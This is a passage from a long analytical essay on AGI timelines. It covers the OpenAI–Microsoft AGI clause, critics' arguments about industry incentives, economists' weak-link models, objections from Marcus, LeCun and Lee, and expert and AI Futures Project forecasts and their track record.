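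The charter's definition was too vague to settle such a dispute. The $100 billion in the 2023 agreement was reportedly the maximum profit OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, and AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate that much. This made commercial sense for Microsoft, which could not lose its rights until OpenAI could pay what it owed. But it fails as a definition of intelligence, because a company could earn that much from a narrow product or invent AGI and fail to sell it.

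In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. Altman's remark to Forbes that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI therefore did not take any rights away from Microsoft.

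Under the current terms, which date from 27 April 2026, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The percentage stays the same, but the total is capped. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) put the revenue share at 20% and quoted a person familiar with Microsoft's position, who was glad to be rid of "the fear of them triggering the AGI clause".

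Even a small chance of losing so valuable a licence is worth paying to remove, so Microsoft's relief does not show that it thought AGI was near. But for almost seven years, a great deal of money depended on who could declare that AGI had arrived. It no longer does, so that money cannot explain why Altman said in July that the singularity was here.

Amazon's deal with OpenAI may include a similar clause. Amazon has agreed to invest up to $50 billion, $35 billion of it under certain conditions. While the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported that those conditions might be an AGI milestone or a public share offering, according to The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. Amazon's public filing mentions a milestone, but GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* notes that the text defining it is blacked out. Outsiders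 therefore can't tell whether the milestone involves AGI.

### Origin, function and truth

The critics' case runs together where the prediction comes from, whom it serves and whether it is true. Each needs its own evidence.

The prediction began outside the AI industry. Alan Turing said in a 1951 radio broadcast that people should expect machines to overtake them and eventually "to take control". A Lawfare review of a book by Becker traces the modern vision to the novelist Vernor Vinge, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were all writing long before ChatGPT. People had little to gain from making the prediction then. Shane Legg recalled that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe", and that researchers still rolled their eyes in DeepMind's early days.

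Investors decided which believers in AGI got to run laboratories. Yudkowsky reportedly introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of their first big backers and later helped set up OpenAI. Companies that exist to build AGI also attract staff who already expect it, while doubters work elsewhere. Agreement inside a laboratory is therefore weak evidence about AGI, even if everyone there is sincere.

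The critics have shown that the prediction can benefit the companies, but not how much. Nobody quoted here has measured how much investment would disappear or how many laws would pass if company leaders stopped talking about AGI. Barkett did not study whether readers believed the essays. O'Sullivan goes further than his evidence allows when he calls the diversion of attention "neither accidental nor benign". People often benefit from beliefs they hold honestly, so he would need something like internal documents to show intent.

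The critics are least convincing on whether the industry's claims are true. In 2025 AI Now supported its case by arguing that large models can only reflect, compress or remix what people have made, a view that the proofs of 2026 have made hard to maintain. Defector was still comparing the technology to autocorrect in September 2026. A reader could reject both judgements and still accept everything the critics say about the companies' interests.

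O'Sullivan argues, however, that the prediction of AGI is self-fulfilling, because investors fund AGI when it seems near, researchers follow the money, and other approaches to AI lose support. If he is right, the industry's talk makes AGI more likely to arrive soon, which supports the claim that it is near. But AGI would then depend on people continuing to believe in it and fund it, which counts against the claim that it is inevitable.

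### What the companies' defenders can reply

People outside the companies also expect AGI soon. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that it was perhaps five years away, and scoffed at the suggestion that this was a matter of faith. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. Neither has an obvious commercial reason to exaggerate.

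Critics respond that researchers are not necessarily independent just because AI companies don't employ them. O'Sullivan says that philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, have funded much of the research on AI risk and so shaped what researchers study. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises broadcasters for treating people who build AI as the natural authorities on it and everyone else as sceptics. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* warns policymakers against an "illusion of consensus". AI Now cites a survey in which most researchers doubted that scaling current methods would lead to AGI.

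These are good reasons not to treat Krueger and Hinton as representative of their profession, but they do not show that either man is wrong. Krueger, however, supports only the claim that AGI is near, not that it is inevitable, since he wants developers to "stop immediately".

Another reply is that warnings of extinction make odd marketing, since few businesses tell customers that their product may kill them, and such warnings invite regulation. They can also coincide with real costs. In September OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 while Altman was warning about safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

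The Contrarian answers that arms makers and cult leaders have long profited from predictions of apocalypse, because awe brings in money. It grants that many people who fear AI are sincere, but suspects that a slowdown would give some companies time to improve their profits before a share offering. If rushing to market and holding back both count as chasing money, no behaviour could count against the theory. Heaven finds much the same fault in belief in AGI. A fairer test is whether a company supports rules that would bind it and hurt its business. Support for compulsory outside testing or a legal limit on training would be hard to dismiss as advertising, whereas vague warnings commit a company to very little.

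The industry is also divided. Huang, whose company sells the chips, called talk of the singularity "made up", and for years Microsoft had a financial reason to deny that AGI had arrived. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* describes the public debate as a battle between factions, only some of which are motivated by revenue. Barkett answers that the rivals differ in style but share a structure, since Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, but both put their companies at the centre of the future. This account fits Altman and Amodei but does little to explain Huang's position.

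The critics also have a story to promote. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* examines how rival visions of AI risk influence regulation, including those of critical scholars, who stress present harms, as well as those of people who fear extinction and people who want to speed AI up. If having an agenda discredited a forecast, it would also discredit the critics' doubts about AGI.

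In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the coming year would matter greatly. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he also urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question left is how to build it safely. Wang has as much to gain as any executive from claiming that superintelligence is near, but he questioned its inevitability, the claim that critics consider most useful to companies like his.

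## The case that AGI will come slowly or needs new methods

Some people expect AI to transform the world but think the companies' dates are wrong. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the economist Charles Jones argue that AI's effects will be spread over decades because institutions change slowly and there are tasks AI cannot yet do. Gary Marcus and the AI researchers François Chollet and Yann LeCun argue that language models lack something general intelligence requires. If they are right, AGI may not be near. AGI could still arrive early if only its effects are slow. For example, a company could build it in 2029, and most workplaces could take until 2050 to reorganise around it.

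### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that it will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products, and adoption is the decision to use them. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a better model does not automatically speed up the later steps.

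In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) also said he expects institutions to take decades to reorganise around AI, a process he calls adaptation and thinks has hardly begun. In medicine, for example, an AI might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years.

Companies also have a good reason to adopt agents slowly, because agents have become much more capable without becoming much more dependable. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of its tasks, so a company can give it only those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team measured this consistency and whether agents handled small changes in their surroundings, detected their own failures,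 and failed in ways people could repair. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Software engineering is a useful test because programmers have adopted AI quickly and face little regulation. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, from AI as Normal Technology, divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody can maintain and answer for. Narayanan estimates that coding is perhaps a third of the work. If AI reduced the time it takes to zero, an engineer would work 1.5 times as fast. This helps explain how AI could write 90% of Anthropic's code but, by Amodei's estimate, make the company only 15–20% faster.

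The one-third share will not hold for every project. When agents translated Bun into Rust, the old program already served as the specification, so coding was a much larger share of the work. Narayanan lists the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems as a barrier to adoption. Unlike electricity, which could not rewire a factory by itself, AI agents may lower that barrier by rewriting those systems.

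Narayanan agrees with people who say AGI is already here, if they mean that today's models could transform the economy once firms and governments deal with reliability, integration and regulation. He thinks that would happen over a couple of decades even if models stopped improving. He therefore disagrees with the companies mostly about the consequences of AGI.

The latest statement of this view came on 10 November 2026, when Narayanan and Kapoor announced a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They don't treat that pace as fixed. For instance, they note that clinical trials take years and ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing.

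They also see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. To measure it, they give agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that researchers have already worked on but not yet published, so the agents cannot look up the answer. The judges have thought about the problem for months, and they firmly rejected the agents' first papers.

One of Narayanan's judgements is now out of date. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of science, with a few possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Four months later, Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Inc. Russia reported that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed a series of independent checks by 27 November, and that the proof passed. Narayanan's point about work that is hard to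 check still holds, as does Inc. Russia's observation that AI cannot shorten the physical experiments that physics, chemistry and biology depend on.

Narayanan makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, which he says could make AI's future effects very different from its past ones. This is a large exception, since several of the companies predict recursive self-improvement.

### Weak links

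Suppose a consultant's report takes ten hours, nine for research and writing and one for talking to the client. If AI does the research and writing instantly, the report still takes an hour, so the consultant works ten times as fast. Making the AI better at research and writing wouldn't save any more time, but halving the conversation with the client would double the consultant's speed.

The conversation is what Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls a weak link. Economists call such tasks complements, because more of one cannot easily make up for less of another. Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification,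 antibiotics and the internet arrived. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, concludes that AI will not change that rate much for some time. Jones thinks growth may well accelerate, but slowly.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much output would rise if AI could do one group of tasks with unlimited productivity. It would grow by a factor of

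(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the group's share of total costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At 0, no substitution is possible, and at 1 or above, unlimited output of one task is enough for unlimited output overall. If s is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the factor is 10, as it was for the consultant. If σ is instead 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the factor is only about 2.7.

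They apply the formula to an AI that does all cognitive work, which they assume makes up a third of the American economy. With σ at 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75, it more than triples, so the result depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows precisely. They also hold the output of every other task fixed. But the consultant could spend the nine saved hours on other clients, and if displaced office workers likewise moved to tasks that AI could not do, GDP would rise further.

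Jones and Tonetti then build a model of growth in which automation produces new ideas and the ideas allow more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their old trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (No real economy can have infinite income, so the model must break down before then.)

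These scenarios are better read as illustrations than as forecasts, because they rest on estimates of past automation that Jones and Tonetti obtained by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool about which tasks firms had automated. They call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the smallest annual advantage of machines over workers that fits the data falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

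Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Recent progress in coding gives this some support. In slides from February 2026, Jones listed agents that automate most coding as a possibility for the next decade, and within months AI was writing 80% of Anthropic's code. But software is about 2% of the American economy. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is lower.

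Jones also mentions Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. Radiologists are now more numerous and earn more, because they do more than read scans. A job can survive the automation of most of its tasks, and the people who do the remaining tasks become more valuable.

Weak links in the economy don't necessarily delay AGI. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. An AI could match people at almost all intellectual tasks and still be unable to do these. Weak links would delay AGI only if they were in AI research itself, such as experiments that can't be sped up.

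### When the text runs out

Language models learn first from text that people have written, and the supply is limited. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that, on current trends, developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues. A common rule of thumb is that the best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so the text needed doubles every year. By this rough calculation, if a model needed 15 trillion tokens in 2024, its successor in 2028 would need 240 trillion. Epoch AI put the usable stock at about 300 trillion.

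Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the limited supply of human text fairly smoothly, because AI agents can generate new data by acting in simulations and in the real world. Reinforcement learning already reduces the need for it, because developers supply problems and a way to score attempts, without having to provide written answers.

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that the scarce input for training is outside confirmation that text is true, and that text itself was never scarce. A model can write as much text as anyone wants, but training on it without that confirmation makes later models narrower and less tied to reality. They recommend getting confirmation from commerce, where a payment clears or a shipment arrives. They work for Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces, so the recommendation suits their employer.

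Even so, their distinction fits the results of 2026 well. AI has advanced most in mathematics, where proof checkers can confirm that a proof is correct, and much less in fiction and evaluation design, which have no comparable check.

The shortage of text has not stopped progress yet. But the period in which Villalobos and colleagues estimated that text would run out has only just begun, and a large supply of verified proofs may do little to improve a model's judgement about people.

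### Whether language models need a successor

Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with other methods. In an October 2025 talk described in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he called language models "deeply flawed imitators". He said that the "scaling laws" linking compute to performance are only observed regularities, like Moore's law for computer chips, and that the scaling laws had already begun to fade.

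Marcus is right that nothing guarantees the trend, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores and mathematical proofs that followed in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that it is fading. He can fairly point out that some of this success came from pairing a language model with a symbolic proof checker, the kind of hybrid he has long recommended. Still, the checker only verified the proofs and did not come up with them.

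In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that general intelligence means flexible competence in many environments, and that even solving open mathematical problems does not demonstrate it. That definition is reasonable, but if they attribute every success to "statistical approximation", no result could count against their view.

Marcus's own list of challenges is easier to test. At the end of 2024 he gave Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, a list of ten things he doubted AI would do by the end of 2027. One was to master the basics of an unfamiliar video game within hours, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 measures. Another was to turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and the Lean proofs of 2026 suggest that AI is at least close to doing this. A third was to write books good enough for a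 Pulitzer Prize, which AI still seems far from doing. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, published in September, Marcus (2026) also doubted Musk's forecast that AI would do everything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. One of his reasons was that models still make things up.

Chollet created the ARC tests because he thinks that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and that a model with enough stored knowledge can look intelligent without this ability. According to Narayanan, Chollet believes people build their ideas from a few "atoms of meaning" that they can recombine for any new problem. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that language models can do more than recall, but they don't suggest that the models learn as efficiently as people, since a model may use far more training and computation to reach the same answer.

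LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, prefers to build "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will change instead of which word comes next. He was planning to leave Meta for a start-up devoted to them, according to This Week in NLP (2025). His best-known objection to language models is that errors compound. If every word has a small chance of taking an answer off course, a long answer will almost certainly go wrong.

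Ding and Wang use the same arithmetic for agents. If each step of a six-step purchase succeeds 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds 0.9⁶ of the time, or 53%. At 80% per step, it succeeds 26% of the time. But this assumes that the agent never tries again. If it notices each failure and retries once, the success rate rises from 90% to 99% for each step and from 53% to 94% for the purchase. Retries help explain how AI can produce a correct proof millions of lines long. The objection still holds where an agent can't tell that it has made a mistake, for example when it picks a supplier whose goods turn out to be poor six months later. The proofs and programs of 2026 are also little evidence of how well AI understands the physical world, which is LeCun's larger concern.

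The objection that has held up best in 2026 comes from the journalist Timothy B. Lee. In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, he describes giving ChatGPT an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012 about a maple syrup theft. After nine paragraphs it identified him as the author, but it could not explain how. Lee concludes that models, like people, know things they cannot put into words. But people keep gaining such knowledge as they work, while a model gains it mainly in training, after which its weights stay fixed.

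This is a good answer to Brockman's claim that notes in a scratchpad can serve as memory. If ChatGPT cannot describe what makes Lee's prose recognizable, it cannot save that description for later use. A scientist's hunches about an experiment may be just as hard to put into words. Longer context windows would help, but Lee notes that the leading models have stayed at around a million tokens for a couple of years. He thinks a solution will require at least new agent software, and possibly rethinking the transformer, the network design that today's leading models share.

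Most AI researchers in a 2025 survey also doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI, though they answered before the results of 2026. Even if they are right, finding a new method might not take decades. In February, Amodei saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two, and the companies that need a solution have more researchers and compute to find one than anyone has had before. Lee expects a solution to take longer, but he doesn't claim it is impossible.

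## What forecasters expect and how earlier forecasts fared

Hassabis expects AGI in 2029 or 2030, and Amodei and Altman have talked of earlier dates. Experts as a whole expect it about two decades later. A few independent forecasters agree with the companies, and the best-known group among them now gives earlier dates than most company leaders do.

### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, whose predictions were very accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

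The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

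Headlines tend to omit the condition attached to these dates. Multiplying the figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and a 40% chance by 2050, so the chance doesn't reach 50% until after 2050. The definition also makes the date later. A system would not count as AGI if it did every office job superbly but cost ten times as much as a person, or if it failed at a single occupation, so a company could announce AGI years before this panel agreed.

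The panel's near-term forecast soon looked too cautious. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours in April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Panel members have also raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040, superforecasters more than experts. Neither fact shows that 2050 is too late, since software tasks are only a small part of what the definition requires.

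People arguing against the companies often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about method rather than timing, so someone who expected a new method within two years could have given the same answer as someone who expected AGI in 2100.

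### How wording changes the answer

Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found that a small change in wording moved the forecast by decades. They asked some researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The 69-year gap therefore reflects how people respond to the wording, which is a reason not to treat a survey median as precise.

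The Forecasting Research Institute also had a wording problem in 2025. It asked what share of the panel would eventually say that progress by 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of each. The two differ because a forecaster who is almost certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out.

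### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In a survey Anthropic published in October, 91% of the 1,334 staff who took part expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of 10,980 US adults. The staff answered between 9 and 12 August. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned the adults between 11 and 23 August and weighted their answers to match the population. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the public figure rose to 44% in a second poll of 7,613 people in September.

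An AI that made a Nobel-level discovery might still be unable to learn a new job, so it would not necessarily be AGI. The survey also covered ordinary work. Staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, and US workers said 28% of theirs. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the survey, says the median member of staff expected AI to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030. Anthropic's researchers also calculated that people's answers implied economic growth in 2030 of 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Even the public's figure is more than double last year's US growth of 2.2%.

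Anthropic staff and the public rate today's AI similarly, but staff expect it to improve much faster. About a quarter of each group thought an existing system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Nine in ten staff expected this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

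Familiarity with AI may explain some of the gap. The survey listed eight tasks, from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery, and asked whether AI would manage at least seven of them in 2030. Among Americans who had never used AI, 28% thought so, compared with 56% of those who used it regularly at work and 96% of Anthropic's staff. But people who expect AI to improve quickly are also more likely to use it and to apply for a job at Anthropic, where employees gain if others share their expectations. The survey can't separate these effects.

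### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, leading to superintelligence by the end of the year. The group has since published its reasons each time it changed its forecasts.

By AGI the group means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a high bar. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought AGI as likely as not:

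| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (Kokotajlo early in the year, Lifland in July) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Neither of them expected AGI in 2027 when *AI 2027* came out. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but the most likely year can be earlier than the median. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance and no other year more than 15%, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2028.

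Both moved later during 2025, partly because events were moving more slowly than the scenario described. Lifland also corrected errors in the group's model and accounted for evidence that AI was slowing some programmers down. A new model in December put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes a significant part of this change to the group now expecting AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

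Newspapers then reported that the group had pushed back its date for the end of the world. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project objected that journalists had compared the most likely year in its old forecast with a different kind of figure from the new model. Journalists had also mistaken the model's default settings, which were Lifland's, for Kokotajlo's opinion, and some newspapers implied that the group had once been confident about 2027. These were mistakes, but the journalists were right that the forecast dates had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half.

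In April 2026 both reversed direction and moved their AGI forecasts about a year and a half earlier, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. New models had kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. He lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AI would need to take over coding, from three years to one. This lower threshold is a judgement that no measurement can settle yet.

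By August the group wanted a method that depended less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, started from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2x, so programmers gained an extra 1x over working alone. He estimated that this extra doubles every five months and that a company would no longer need human programmers once the speed-up reached 20x, an extra of 19:

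log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

That calculation leads to May 2028. METR had measured a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x in a study that it thought understated the effect. Starting from 1.04x, the same calculation takes nearly nine doublings and leads to the spring of 2030. A large disagreement about the current speed-up therefore moves the date by only two years, provided that the portion above 1x keeps doubling every five months. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own forecasts, which combined several methods, still differed widely. Kokotajlo thought there was a 90% chance that AI would automate coding by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance to its happening by October 2070.

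The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

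The forecasters used several methods to arrive at 2027, though the simplest gave dates as late as mid-2028. The methods are not independent, because most rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's employees report about their own work. Anthropic had the most important evidence redacted from METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and OpenAI soon found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models. Mowshowitz, in TheZvi, thinks the group moved its forecast in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that people should have changed their minds months earlier, based on the evidence they already had.

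All of these November dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. Lifland and his colleagues want the companies to pause and governments to follow with an international agreement, so they do not regard AGI as inevitable.

### How *AI 2027* has fared so far

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that the quantities they had predicted were growing at about 65% of the forecast pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August.

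These averages hide large differences. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, noted that in February the authors estimated the speed-up for programmers at only 17% of what they had predicted. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the average. Lab revenue was then 80% of the prediction and has since exceeded it. By November the authors thought AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

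Naam's comparison is harsher. He calculates that in the companies' internal work, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He says the original scenario overestimated such task lengths more than a hundredfold. Its authors had expected a gap between METR's tidy tasks and real work, but not one that large. So *AI 2027* forecast revenue well but badly overestimated how much work a company can hand over to an agent, which is closer to what AGI requires.

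### Leaders were early and an influential model was late

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks prominent predictions, had graded five of them by September. It marked one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It marked four wrong: Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Hinton's about radiologists.

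Five predictions chosen because they drew attention are a poor sample, and the misses are not equally bad. Musk's was simply wrong. Amodei's was wrong about the world's code, but Anthropic had reached 90% by February 2026. Altman had said only that agents "may" join the workforce, and programmers were already using them in 2025, so whether his prediction missed depends on how much change the agents had to bring about. Still, all four misses were in the same direction.

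Anthropic forecast powerful AI, roughly Amodei's "country of geniuses", by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a forecast, tried to make that forecast precise enough to test, and judged it unlikely to come true. The deadline is a few months away and models still don't learn on the job as people do, so Anthropic will probably miss it.

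One participant in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that chief executives keep pushing back their predicted dates so that AGI is always the same number of years away. Musk's predictions fit that pattern better than those of Hassabis, who has stayed close to 2030.

Critics of the companies have made fewer dated predictions, so their accuracy is harder to judge. When they have named things AI would not do soon, they have tended to underestimate its progress, as Marcus did with some items on his list for 2027.

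The most influential forecast of the early 2020s also looks too late. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, Bio Anchors, estimated how much computation AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers would have that much. Its forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices but badly wrong about algorithms. She expected their efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year.

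Because of this and smaller errors, the model assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase would take almost 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had relied mainly on a single paper about image recognition, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. She lowered the estimate further because she suspected that progress on such a narrow benchmark overstated progress towards AGI. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her mistake is a good reason to distrust forecasts that rest on one uncertain growth rate, including recent ones that give early dates.

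But it is too soon to call Bio Anchors wrong about AGI itself. Astral Codex Ten says that dates in the 2050s no longer seem plausible, but the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave 2050 this spring. One of Cotra's inputs has proved wrong, but her assumption that enough effective compute produces AGI has yet to be tested.

### Good forecasts for 2025 did not settle the AGI date

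A better-designed test comes from 421 people who predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mainly through its posts on X and its monthly newsletter. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
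| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well but were poor at predicting effects beyond benchmarks. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

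Half of these forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so the group was far from typical. Those who expected this by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how much the scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for dates decades away, are an example. A forecaster's success at predicting benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence for that person's AGI date.

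### Why agreement counts for less than it seems
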